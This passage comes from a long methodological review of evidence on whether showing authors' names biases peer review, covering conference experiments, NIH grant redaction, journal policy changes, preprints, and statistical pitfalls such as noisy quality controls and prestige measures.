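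The bidding may have given a paper different kinds of reviewers depending on whether they saw the authors' names. Someone who saw the names might have chosen the paper out of interest in the author's earlier work, while someone who did not might have chosen it for its topic. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot say that two identical reviewers would have reached different conclusions if only one had seen the names. They also say the experiment might have understated the effect, because reviewers who saw the names saw them only in the conference software, not on the manuscripts, and because some members of the blind group may have looked the authors up.

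The discussion period provided a further test, because reviewers who had not seen the names now learned them. They changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had already seen the names changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This does not show that the names were unimportant, because few reviewers in either group changed their scores and the comparison did not examine whether the changes favoured famous authors.

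### When the measure of quality is unreliable

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) argues that the statistical test used at WSDM can find bias when there is none. Suppose a paper by a famous author and a paper by an unknown author get the same average score from two blind reviewers. If famous authors generally write better papers, the famous author was probably unlucky with those reviewers and the unknown author lucky. Two more reviewers would then tend to prefer the famous author's paper even if they ignored the names, and the test would wrongly attribute this preference to fame.

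Stelmakh and colleagues simulated conferences without any bias to see how often a test would find bias anyway. They assumed a correlation of 0.6 between blind reviewers, higher than the real one at WSDM. Even so, a test that should have given a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time could give one in half the simulations or more, depending on how strongly the authors' status correlated with the quality of their papers. Enlarging the conference made false positives more common, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the spurious difference.

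The published figures allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter at WSDM. With a correlation of 0.38 between individual reviewers, only about 55 per cent of the variance in two reviewers' average score reflects something on which reviewers agree. In the original analysis, the logarithm of the odds of a favourable recommendation rises by 0.80 for each standard deviation in that average. If famous authors' papers are really better by *d* standard deviations, the analysis will mistakenly add about

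0.80 × (0.45/0.55) × d = 0.65d

to the apparent effect of fame, also measured in log odds. The same formula applies to universities and companies.

| Status cue | Quality gap that would make the result non-significant | Quality gap that would explain the whole effect |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Top university | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Top company | 0.41 | 1.13 |

A difference in quality of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would make the result for famous authors non-significant. The real difference may well be larger, since each of these authors had already had at least three papers accepted by the conference. But it would have to be much larger to explain the whole effect, especially for companies. These figures treat each cue separately and don't account for the other objections, so they only indicate how sensitive each result is to differences in quality.

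Stelmakh and colleagues also criticise the test for assuming a particular mathematical relationship between a paper's quality and its chance of approval, and for treating all reviews as independent even when the same person wrote several. They propose an alternative that needs no estimate of quality. It pairs a reviewer who saw the names with one who did not, and counts only the papers on which they disagree. If names have no influence, either reviewer is equally likely to be the one who supports the paper. Suppose the reviewer who saw the names was the supporter in 32 of 50 disagreements (64 per cent) about famous authors' papers, but in only 96 of 200 (48 per cent) about other papers. That difference would be evidence that the names helped famous authors.

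However, no new test could correct for the bidding. If names attracted lenient reviewers to famous authors' papers, those papers would receive kinder reviews even if the names didn't affect how anyone read them. Stelmakh and colleagues also constructed a case in which a standard program for assigning papers created a similar problem without any bidding. They recommend hiding names during bidding, assigning two reviewers to each paper, and only then randomly choosing which reviewer sees the names.

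Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to determine whether WSDM's reviewers were biased. Their criticism does not apply to the finding that reviewers bid on fewer papers when they saw names, because that finding does not depend on the disputed test. The case for bias in the reviews themselves is weaker than it first appeared. The result for companies is the least sensitive to errors in measuring quality, but names had also influenced who bid on those papers.

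### The same submissions, two lists of winners

Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, also had every submission reviewed both with and without names. Their experiment covered 530 submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making, most of them abstracts of about 600 words. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems.

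Two lists can differ a great deal without any bias, so this difference doesn't show that the names changed most of the programme. Pleskac and colleagues found that both systems were only moderately reliable, and attribute some of the disagreement to this. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two parallel committees reviewed some of the same papers. From its results they estimate that if the conference repeated its selection, it would accept between 38 and 64 per cent of the papers it had accepted the first time. The 40 per cent agreement between single-blind and double-blind review is near the bottom of that range, so most of the disagreement could be noise.

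The ratings did show some systematic differences. When reviewers saw names, they favoured submissions with more senior co-authors, as expected if they deferred to experience. But they also favoured first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists, which does not fit a general preference for high rank. Reviewers might be deliberately generous to students, or might see a student working with a senior researcher as a promising combination. Seeing names also led them to rate Asian first authors lower relative to white first authors, which has no obvious connection with expertise.

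The results for gender were mixed. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings under both systems, especially when names were hidden. But a larger share of men among the co-authors lowered a submission's ratings under double-blind review compared with single-blind review. Reviewers who could not see names presumably did not know the authors' gender, so the higher blind ratings for male first authors may reflect their topics, their writing, or chance.

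Pleskac and colleagues also checked whether seeing names helped reviewers pick better work. Among submissions accepted as talks, ratings made with or without names did not predict the quality of the talk, the number of questions or the size of the audience. This is weak evidence about the original ratings, because the conference had already removed the submissions that reviewers liked least. The ratings did predict the quality of a subset of the posters and, across all submissions, which ones would eventually be published, but neither system predicted these outcomes much better than the other.

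The single-blind ratings did not predict publication better than the double-blind ratings, which is some evidence that authors' names gave reviewers little useful information. Single-blind ratings might even have had an advantage, since journals that show reviewers authors' names may reproduce the same preferences. The evidence is not conclusive, because publication is a crude measure of quality and random disagreement between reviewers could hide a small benefit. In a similar experiment at another conference, Uchida (2025) found that hiding names narrowed the gaps in scores by student status and institutional rank.

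### Redacted grant applications

NIH grant reviewers are supposed to consider the applicant's qualifications and institution, so a reviewer who scores an application differently after seeing the name is not necessarily breaking the rules. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested whether hiding applicants' identities would reduce the gap in scores between Black and white applicants. Their results also bear on reputation, although they did not design the study to measure it.

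The experiment used 1,200 applications that the NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had submitted 400 of these. Another 400 came from white scientists and matched the first group in original scores and in features such as career stage and institutional funding. The remaining 400 were a random sample of applications by white scientists. Staff spent two to eight hours removing identifying details from a copy of each application and another two to four hours checking it. Three new reviewers scored the original and three scored the redacted version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

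| Applicants | Average score, original | Average score, redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 |

Redaction made scores worse for white applicants and hardly changed them for Black applicants, so it roughly halved the gap. But the main test, specified in advance, compared the changes for Black applicants and matched white applicants, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). A secondary comparison with the random sample was significant. Nakamura and colleagues emphasise that both comparisons show the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main test would have been.

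Reviewers' guesses about race make direct racial discrimination an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Redaction cut the share of reviewers who correctly identified Black applicants as Black from 58 to 28 per cent, yet these applicants' scores barely changed. Reviewers still correctly identified white applicants as white 87 per cent of the time, down from 93, yet white applicants' scores got worse. Redaction seems to have removed some other information that had helped white applicants. However, reviewers guessed applicants' race after scoring, and some may have suspected that the study was about race and tried not to appear prejudiced.

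Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Redaction may have removed a halo effect that tended to favour white scientists and came from the reputations of applicants and their institutions. Or it may have damaged the applications, because applicants wrote them expecting reviewers to know who they were. For example, the leading user of a technique might not describe it in detail. Removing that person's name would leave a gap in the proposal, and a lower score could be correct.

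The redaction was also incomplete, as reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group for 22 per cent of the redacted applications. Excluding these reviews did not noticeably change the main result. The study was large, with 7,155 reviews, but the effects were small. Redaction changed white applicants' scores by 0.14 standard deviations in the matched sample and 0.21 in the random one.

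### Applicants who hid their own names

If redaction has an effect because it damages applications, that effect should disappear once applicants know that reviewers will not see their names. The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which funds young American researchers in chemistry and the life sciences, began asking applicants to write anonymous proposals in 2020. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, by Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, compares the award years 2017 to 2020, when reviewers saw names, with 2021 to 2024, when they did not. The foundation changed its policy rather than running an experiment, and different people applied in each period.

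The foundation hid names only in the first round, when reviewers chose about 100 short proposals a year to be developed into full applications. Hultgren and colleagues calculated a relative advantage for each group of institutions by dividing the group's success rate by that of all applicants. A value above 1 means the group did better than average.

| Rank of institution | Advantage in the first round, names shown | Advantage in the first round, names hidden |
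|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 11–25 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 26–50 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 51–96 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Other | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The top institutions' advantage shrank, but part of the change would have happened anyway. The foundation received fewer applications in the later period, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but chose about the same number, so the average success rate in the first round rose from 30 to 42 per cent. A relative advantage tends to shrink when more people succeed, and it would disappear if everyone did. If reviewers' opinions followed a bell curve and their preference for the top ten institutions stayed the same, the advantage of those institutions would have fallen from 1.6 to about 1.4. It fell to 1.2, so the higher success rate explains less than half of the change.

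The final awards changed even more. The top 25 institutions won 75 per cent of them when reviewers saw names in the first round, and 45 per cent after names were hidden in that round. The change in which applicants advanced cannot explain all of this drop, because the top 25 institutions' share of invitations fell only from about 47 to 40 per cent. If the later rounds had favoured those institutions as much as before, they would still have won about 69 per cent of the awards.

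The drop may have been larger because some first-round reviewers also judged the full applications, which did show names. They may have stuck to the opinion they formed of a proposal before they knew who wrote it. The foundation had also told reviewers that it wanted to study institutional bias, which could have made them more careful not to favour famous universities. Chance could also have contributed, since the figures cover only 38 awards in the earlier period and 32 in the later one.

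Top institutions kept some advantage in the first round even when names were hidden. Hultgren and colleagues suggest this reflects real differences in candidates and resources, including help with writing applications. They also report that reviewers found the anonymous proposals easier to read, but don't say whether reviewers thought they were missing useful information.

### Comparing the studies

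The effects in the table below are in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The WSDM result for famous authors is the closest match to Huber and colleagues' experiment with a Nobel laureate, but it depends on adjusting for the quality of different papers.

| Study | Design | Sample | Cue | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Each paper randomly given one kind of review | 1,498 economics papers | Name and institution | Lower acceptance without names, mainly just below the top universities and outside universities | Possibly too few papers from the very top universities |
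| Tomkins and colleagues | Every paper reviewed both ways | 500 computer science papers | Fame, university and company | Odds of a favourable review multiplied by 1.63, 1.58 and 2.10 | Unreliable measure of quality, and bidding with names visible |
| Fox and colleagues | Each paper randomly given one kind of review | 3,739 ecology submissions, 1,432 of them reviewed | Name and country | Less reviewer bias by country when names were hidden | Country is an indirect sign of expertise |
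| Pleskac and colleagues | Every submission reviewed both ways | 530 conference submissions | Seniority, career stage, race and gender | 40% agreement on top submissions, with names helping senior co-authors and some junior first authors | Much of the disagreement may be noise |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Every application reviewed both ways | 1,200 grant applications | Applicant and institution | White applicants' scores worse by 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations after redaction | Redaction may have damaged the applications |
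| Hultgren and colleagues | Before and after a change of policy | 2,291 initial proposals | Institution | Top ten's first-round advantage fell from 1.6 to 1.2 | Different applicants and a higher success rate in the later period |

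## Review records, policy changes and failed anonymity

Few journals will let researchers run randomized experiments on real submissions, but most keep records of what reviewers recommended and what editors decided. These records can cover far more papers than an experiment, and they describe decisions that mattered to the people involved. But well-known authors may get better scores because they write better papers, so a gap in scores is not enough to prove bias.

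Researchers therefore look for cases in which something other than a paper's quality determined whether reviewers saw the authors' names. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) describes an accidental case at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Its proposals sometimes listed some of their authors only as "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack found that hiding a high-status author's name reduced a proposal's chances of publication more than hiding a low-status author's name. They estimated that visible status explained up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between authors. Such accidents are rare, so most studies rely on a change of policy.

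### A conference that began hiding names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. It publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers, so in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) could compare scores before and after the change. They analysed 5,027 papers from 2017 to 2020 and ranked each year's papers by how often other researchers had cited their authors.

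Their main test was whether prestige made less difference to scores once the conference hid names. In 2017, the gap in expected score between the most and the least prestigious teams was 0.92 points on a ten-point scale. In the next two years, with names hidden, it was 0.82 points. The change was far from significant (p = 0.68), but the estimate is too imprecise to show that hiding names had no effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 0.55-point reduction in the gap, more than half of it, to a 0.36-point increase.

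Sun and colleagues then divided the papers into thirds by prestige to check whether the effect was confined to the top. Papers in the top third scored lower in 2018 than in 2017 (p = 0.0035), while scores in the other two thirds did not change significantly. No third's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, both years in which the conference hid authors' names. Sun and colleagues conclude that double-blind review removed an advantage that prestigious authors had enjoyed.

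However, a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the two falls differ. In the regression used for the main test, scores dropped by about 0.3 points for the most prestigious authors and 0.2 for the least. Falls in both groups could mean that reviewers were harsher in 2018. The conference's decisions did not change significantly, perhaps because many of the top authors' papers were good enough to be accepted without the advantage of prestige.

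Reviewers also disagreed more when they could not see authors' names. Sun and colleagues suggest that a name gives all the reviewers of a paper the same cue. If so, an editor who treats their agreement as independent confirmation may be counting the name's influence twice.

To test whether blind reviewers made better decisions, Sun and colleagues counted the citations each rejected paper received in the two years after it first appeared. Papers that the conference rejected in 2018 had fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that it turned away fewer good papers. The difference was especially large for papers that their authors first posted online after the decision, and Sun and colleagues think this is because reviewers could not have found those authors' names online. But authors may post their most promising papers early and hold back the rest. Sun and colleagues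 also raise the possibility that blind reviewers were harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

The switch applied to every submission, so authors could choose whether to submit but not how the conference would review their papers. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in author prestige between the 2017 and 2018 submissions (p = 0.13), but the quality of the papers could still have differed. They also had no comparison conference that kept single-blind review, so they could not separate the effect of the new policy from the effects of anything else that changed that year.

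In 2020 the conference replaced its ten-point scale with one with only four possible scores. Before the change, a team ten percentiles lower in prestige had an acceptance rate about 3 percentage points lower, and afterwards the difference was about 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that a coarse scale leaves less room for small favours to well-known authors. But reviewers officially saw no names in either year, so some of the original difference probably arose because more prestigious teams wrote better papers, and a coarser scale could have blurred that difference in quality too.

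### Journals that let authors choose

Comparing papers with and without author names is especially misleading when authors choose whether to hide their names. The publisher of *Nature* offered this choice at 25 journals from 2015 to 2017. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) cites an analysis of 128,454 of the resulting papers, in which authors from less prestigious institutions were more likely to choose double-blind review. According to Smirnova and colleagues, the journals accepted 25 per cent of the papers whose authors hid their names and 44 per cent of the others. Nobody can tell from these figures whether anonymity hurt the authors who chose it or whether their papers were weaker.

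Smirnova and colleagues avoided this comparison in their own study of 57 physical-science journals from IOP Publishing. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of these journals began encouraging authors to remove their names, a few at a time. IOP Publishing says in *Can offering choice to researchers reduce researcher bias?* that it made anonymity voluntary to give authors a choice and to help test whether anonymity reduces bias. The company also estimated that enforcing anonymity would take editors another 1,878 hours a year.

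Only 22 per cent of the papers submitted under the new policy were anonymous. Smirnova and colleagues compared all the papers submitted before and after each journal's change, whether or not the authors hid their names:

effect of the policy = (after − before, at journals that had switched) − (after − before, at journals that had not).

This method, called difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between journals and for changes that affected all of them, such as the pandemic. Because it counts everyone, the result isn't biased by the unusual mix of authors who chose anonymity. It could still be biased if the policy changed who submitted papers, but Smirnova and colleagues found no sign of this in authors' publication or citation records. The researchers also checked editors' initial decisions about which papers to send to reviewers. The policy should have made no difference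 at that stage because editors could always see the names, and the researchers found no significant effect.

The table below gives the results in percentage points. A favourable review recommended acceptance or revision. The last column estimates the effect of anonymity on authors who chose it because of the policy. This estimate is larger than the policy's effect, which is an average over all authors, including the majority who kept their names on their papers.

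| First author's citations | Policy's effect on favourable reviews | Policy's effect on acceptance | Anonymity's effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 | +5.6 | +19 |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 | −4.6 | −14.9 |
| More than 100 | −1.0 (not significant) | −2.2 (not significant) | −8.6 (not significant) |

The policy affected acceptance more than the average review, apparently because editors tend to follow the most negative reviewer, so one reviewer's change of opinion can decide whether a paper is accepted.

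If reviewers had been deferring to eminence, the most cited authors should have lost the most under the policy. In the last column, their estimated loss is smaller than that of authors with 1 to 100 citations, though the estimates are imprecise and the true order could be different. Smirnova and colleagues point out that the most cited authors hid their names less often, so the policy had less opportunity to affect them, but the last column already allows for that. The clearest result is that authors with no citations did better under the policy, which may reflect reviewers' distrust of newcomers more than their respect for authorities.

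The estimates in the last column also assume that the policy affected papers only through anonymity. Smirnova and colleagues could not rule out that reviewers rewarded authors for complying with the journal's request. If a journal has limited space, accepting more papers by newcomers also means accepting fewer by others, including authors who kept their names on their papers.

Voluntary anonymity could also fail if only obscure authors chose it, because reviewers could then treat a missing name as a sign of obscurity. At IOP Publishing, however, 19 per cent of the most cited authors chose anonymity. Authors in the United States and Germany also chose it more often than authors in China and India, who may have had more to gain from it. Smirnova and colleagues think many authors do not know whether their names help or hurt them, and warn that the policy may work less well once authors find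 out.

### How often reviewers know anyway

Reviewers may still know who wrote a paper after the name is removed from its title page. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) reports how often reviewers at three software conferences could identify at least one author of a paper they read.

| Conference | Guesses that were correct | Reviews with a correct guess | Papers with at least one correct guess |
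|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 72% | 10% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 85% | 26% | 50% |
| PLDI | 74% | 19% | 56% |

Most reviewers did not guess who the authors were, but those who did were usually right. Self-described experts guessed more often than others but were no more accurate. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) reports that most reviewers at a 2023 theoretical computer science conference likewise said they neither knew nor could guess the authors' identities.

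Leaks of this kind make status effects look smaller than they are. Let *h* be the share of reviewers who know the author when the name is supposed to be visible, and *g* the share who know it when the name is supposed to be hidden. If knowing the name always has the same effect, then

measured effect = (h − g) × effect of knowing the name.

In ordinary single-blind review, *h* is close to 1. With the guessing rates in the table, *g* is between 0.10 and 0.26, so a comparison with double-blind review would detect 74 to 90 per cent of the true effect. It could detect less in practice because famous authors, who have the most to gain from recognition, are probably the easiest to recognise.

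Software may soon make it easier to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave a language model only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to narrow down a list of possible authors. The model kept the true author on the list 84.1 per cent of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. That test is rather easy, since the subject alone rules out most of the other candidates. Under harder conditions, the model still did better than human guessers, who kept the true author 22.0 per cent of the time.

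Reviewers often don't need to guess who wrote a paper, because authors post preprints, public versions of papers that have not yet passed peer review. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) cites a finding that more than a third of reviewers search for preprints of the papers they are reviewing. Its own study concerns the Association for Computational Linguistics, which until February 2024 banned authors from posting preprints shortly before and during review. The share of the association's published papers with a preprint available during review rose from 19.9 per cent in 2023 to 47.8 per cent in 2025. The share was 52.2 per cent for the 50 institutions that published the most and 35.8 per cent for those ranked below 250th.

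Pranav and colleagues also examined 1,923 reviews in which reviewers stated whether they knew who the authors were. Papers from the top 50 institutions scored 3.47 out of 5 when the reviewer knew and 3.21 when they did not. The differences for other institutions were smaller and not significant. The association's conferences had accepted all the papers, which Pranav and colleagues regard as a control for quality. But accepted papers still vary in quality, and a reviewer may be more likely to know who wrote an outstanding one.

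### Preprints as a natural comparison

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses preprints to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, which was officially double-blind. It calls a submission "open" if its authors had posted it on the preprint server arXiv before review began, and "blind" if they had not posted it by the decision. It excludes submissions posted in between.

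Their model allows for better-known authors to write better papers. Let *a* be an author's reputation, *ā* the average reputation of all authors, *Q(a)* the average quality of papers by authors with reputation *a*, and *γ* (gamma) the strength of reviewers' deference. The expected rating is then

- Q(a) + γā for a blind paper, because the reviewer has to assume an average author
- Q(a) + γa for an open paper, because the reviewer can see the author's reputation.

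Ratings should rise with reputation in both groups, because Q(a) does. If reviewers defer to reputation, ratings should rise more steeply for open papers, and the difference between the two slopes is γ. Making names visible would add γ(a − ā) to an author's rating, which would raise ratings for authors with above-average reputations and lower them for those with below-average reputations.

Zhao and colleagues measured reputation mainly by sorting institutions into ten tiers. Since a paper can have authors at several institutions, they tried three ways of scoring a team. The slopes below show how many points a paper gains per tier on the 0-to-10 rating scale.

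| Whose institution counts | Blind slope | Open slope | Difference (γ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors' | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The lowest and highest tiers are nine steps apart, so the differences between them total 0.06 to 0.19 points. Reviewers could give only even-numbered ratings, so if one of a paper's four reviewers chose the next rating up, the paper's average would rise by 0.5 points, more than twice the largest estimate. Most of the advantage of prestigious institutions also appeared among the blind papers, so visible names explain only a small part of it, unless many of the "blind" reviewers also knew who the authors were.

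Reputation made the most difference to whether a paper's average rating reached about 4.5, close to the level needed for acceptance. Even a uniform increase in ratings would change the most decisions among borderline papers, so this does not necessarily mean that reviewers rely more on names when they are unsure.

Authors decide which papers to post as preprints, so posting is not randomised. Open papers came from better-ranked universities on average (343rd, against 427th for blind papers). That difference alone would not distort the comparison, since the model allows for reputation. The problem would be more serious if well-known and unknown authors differed in how they chose which papers to post.

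Suppose papers from top universities are 0.5 points better on average, and paper quality at any university follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that authors at top universities post the better half of their papers as preprints, while other authors post a random half of theirs. The gap in quality would then be 1.3 points among the posted papers and −0.3 points among the rest. The open slope would be much steeper even if no reviewer ever looked for a preprint. Real authors are surely less systematic, but even a slight tendency of this kind would produce a difference as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

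Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too low, although they describe it as an upper bound. Many reviewers of an open paper never see the preprint, and some reviewers of a blind paper guess the author. If 40 per cent of the open paper's reviewers and 10 per cent of the blind paper's reviewers knew the author, then by the formula for leaks the measured effect would be only 30 per cent of the true one. An estimate of 0.19 points would then correspond to an effect of about 0.63 points on a reviewer who knew the name.

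An earlier study of five years of ICLR, which Zhao and colleagues cite, suggests that reviewers do not defer to reputation. It found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on acceptance, which was similar for high- and low-reputation authors. If reviewers deferred to reputation, early posting should have helped well-known authors more. Zhao and colleagues take the result as support for using preprints to sort the papers. They also ran a simulation to separate reputation from quality, in which language models reviewed the same papers under different descriptions of the author.

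### Which authors count as prestigious

All these studies need a measure of prestige, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, Frachtenberg and McConville compared single-blind and double-blind computer systems conferences, using 2,439 papers accepted in 2017. If reviewers favour famous authors when they can see names, single-blind conferences should accept more papers by such authors. Frachtenberg and McConville tried several measures of fame, including the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The first three rows of the table show the highest author score on each paper, averaged across papers.

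| Measure of prestige | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | 272 | 231 |
| h-index | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Citations per publication | 34.2 | 45.5 |
| Papers with an author at a top-50 university | 28.3% | 35.5% |

All four differences are statistically significant. Publication counts suggest that single-blind review favours famous authors, while the other three measures suggest the opposite. Frachtenberg and McConville think this is because different kinds of researchers submit to different conferences. The double-blind conferences were more selective, and their papers had more than twice as many citations three years later. These conferences probably attracted researchers who publish fewer but more influential papers, while more prolific researchers submitted elsewhere. Most of the differences were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the conference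 that published each paper.

Frachtenberg and McConville did not have the rejected papers, so they could not test whether reviewers were biased, and they did not claim to. Studies of a single conference avoid comparing different venues, but they still have to choose a measure of reputation. Sun and colleagues averaged the citations of all a paper's authors, Smirnova and colleagues counted only the first author's, and Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on institutions. None of these measures shows which authors a reviewer would recognise. Frachtenberg and McConville suggest that experimenters could ask reviewers to rate the authors' reputations after all the reviews are in.

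### Bias as a difference between reviewers

Another approach compares different kinds of reviewers instead of different forms of review. Walker, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias*, examined single-blind reviews from the publisher Frontiers and from several computer science conferences. They defined bias as an interaction between the characteristics of authors and reviewers. For institutional prestige, this means

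bias = (P from p − P from o) − (O from p − O from o),

where P and O are the average scores of authors at prestigious and other institutions, and p and o are reviewers at prestigious and other institutions. The subtraction removes any difference in the quality of the two groups' papers, and any general tendency of one group of reviewers to be more generous.

Authors at the most prestigious universities scored higher than those at the least prestigious, by 0.22 points at Frontiers and 0.74 at the international conferences, on ten-point scales. But the advantage did not depend significantly on where the reviewer worked, so Walker and colleagues found no bias as they defined it.

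This definition misses any bias that all reviewers share. Suppose every paper deserves a 6, but every reviewer adds a point for a prestigious university.

| | Reviewer at a prestigious university | Other reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Author at a prestigious university | 7 | 7 |
| Other author | 6 | 6 |

The formula gives (7 − 7) − (6 − 6) = 0, although half of the authors receive an unearned point. The table would look the same if reviewers at prestigious universities added the point out of loyalty to people like themselves and other reviewers added it out of deference. Zuckerman and Merton's comparison of junior and senior referees also could not detect deference that both groups shared.

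Walker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think a shared bias is implausible, at least for gender, because they find it hard to believe that modern female reviewers are biased against women. Even if they are right about gender, their argument does not apply to prestige. A reviewer at a little-known university can easily believe that famous universities produce better research, and may defer to them more readily than a reviewer who works at one.

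## Accurate inference, mistaken belief or favouritism

A reviewer who gives high scores to papers from Harvard may judge Harvard's work accurately, overestimate it, or just like the name. The scores could be the same in each case, so researchers need to know what the reviewer believed about the papers and how good the papers turned out to be to tell these explanations apart.

### Four causes and their predictions

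Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when someone uses membership of a group to predict an individual's quality. It is accurate if the belief about the group is correct and inaccurate if not. For example, a reviewer discriminates accurately by giving a famous name exactly the weight it deserves as evidence, and inaccurately by wrongly believing that students write worse papers. *Taste-based discrimination* comes from liking one group or disliking another, which economists call animus, rather than from a belief about quality. Reviewers may also have other aims, such as favouring a conference paper because they expect its author to give a lively talk.

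In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) reviewed economics research on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 per cent of papers considered false beliefs as a possible cause. They warn that researchers who ignore false beliefs can mistake them for preferences or accurate inference.

The four causes make different predictions about what happens to the quality of the selected papers when a journal or conference hides names.

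| Why reviewers favour a group | Quality of selected papers after names are hidden |
|---|---|
| Accurate belief about its papers | Falls |
| Inaccurate belief about its papers | Rises if the belief is baseless or greatly exaggerated, falls if it is slightly exaggerated |
| Other aims | Stays the same or rises, but the other aim suffers |
| Preference | Rises |

If reviewers have inaccurate beliefs about a group, whether seeing names improves their selection depends on how wrong those beliefs are. Suppose that among papers that read equally well, one group's are better by *d*, but reviewers who see names act as if the difference were *k* times as large. A small mistake about *d* does little harm, because it only swaps papers of nearly equal quality, and the harm grows roughly with the square of the mistake. Reviewers who see names are wrong by (k − 1)d and reviewers who don't are wrong by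 *d*, so seeing names improves the selection if *k* is between 0 and 2. Names therefore still help if reviewers exaggerate a real difference by half, but make the selection worse if they triple it.

### Names at a neuroscience conference

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested these predictions at Cosyne, an annual computational neuroscience conference. In late 2019, 245 reviewers scored 657 submissions from 1 to 10. Each submission consisted of a title, a 300-word description and a two-page explanation. Uchida randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' names, then randomly assigned each submission to two who would and two who would not. Unlike at WSDM, reviewers did not bid on papers, so names could not influence who reviewed what.

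The table shows the average scores by the status of the applicant, the author who submitted the work and would present it.

| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| At a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| At a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names cut the gap between students and others from 0.53 to 0.18 points (over 60 per cent) and the gap between institutions from 0.79 to 0.54 (about 30 per cent). Uchida describes both reductions as significant, but after adjustment for the number of comparisons the p-values are 0.07 and 0.18, so the evidence for the institution effect is fairly weak.

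Students and applicants from lower-ranked institutions scored almost the same whether or not reviewers saw their names. Hiding names narrowed the gaps by lowering the other applicants' scores, which suggests that names had raised senior applicants' scores rather than lowered students' scores. However, reviewers may be harsher towards everyone when they can't see names. If so, hiding names would have removed a penalty against students, but the harsher scoring would have cancelled out the gain.

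The conference accepted 61 per cent of submissions, using both kinds of score. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely than others to get in. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. Hiding names would have made almost no difference to the institution gap at this acceptance rate, because the names had mainly raised the scores of papers that would have got in anyway. If the conference had accepted only 30 per cent, hiding names would have reduced the institution gap from 17 points to 7.

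Five years later, Uchida checked how often other researchers had cited each submission and whether a journal had published it. Blind scores predicted citations as well as the other scores did, and each kind of score would have selected papers of similar quality. Uchida could rule out a loss of more than about 5 citations per accepted paper, compared with an average of 26 per submission. The results were similar for the 551 submissions that reviewers could not have found online. Acceptance itself did not seem to affect later citations much, judging by papers that scored just above and just below the threshold.

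This is good news for conferences that want to hide names, but it is weak evidence about why names matter, because even accurate inference would have improved the selection only slightly. The rank correlation between submissions' blind scores and their citations was 0.26. Suppose that, at equal blind scores, half of the applicants wrote better papers than the other half, by 0.2 standard deviations or about 11 citations. By a rough calculation, a conference with Cosyne's acceptance rate that used this information perfectly would gain only about 0.6 citations per accepted paper, which is far too little for Uchida to detect.

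The same caution applies to *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, which concludes from a similar result that reviewers' preferences were not based on well-calibrated beliefs.

### A noisy control can look like bias

A more sensitive approach compares authors whose written submissions are equally good. Uchida measures that quality using scores from blind reviewers, who saw everything except the names. But one reviewer's score is a noisy measure of quality, and controlling for a noisy measure can create false signs of bias, as Stelmakh and colleagues argued about the WSDM analysis.

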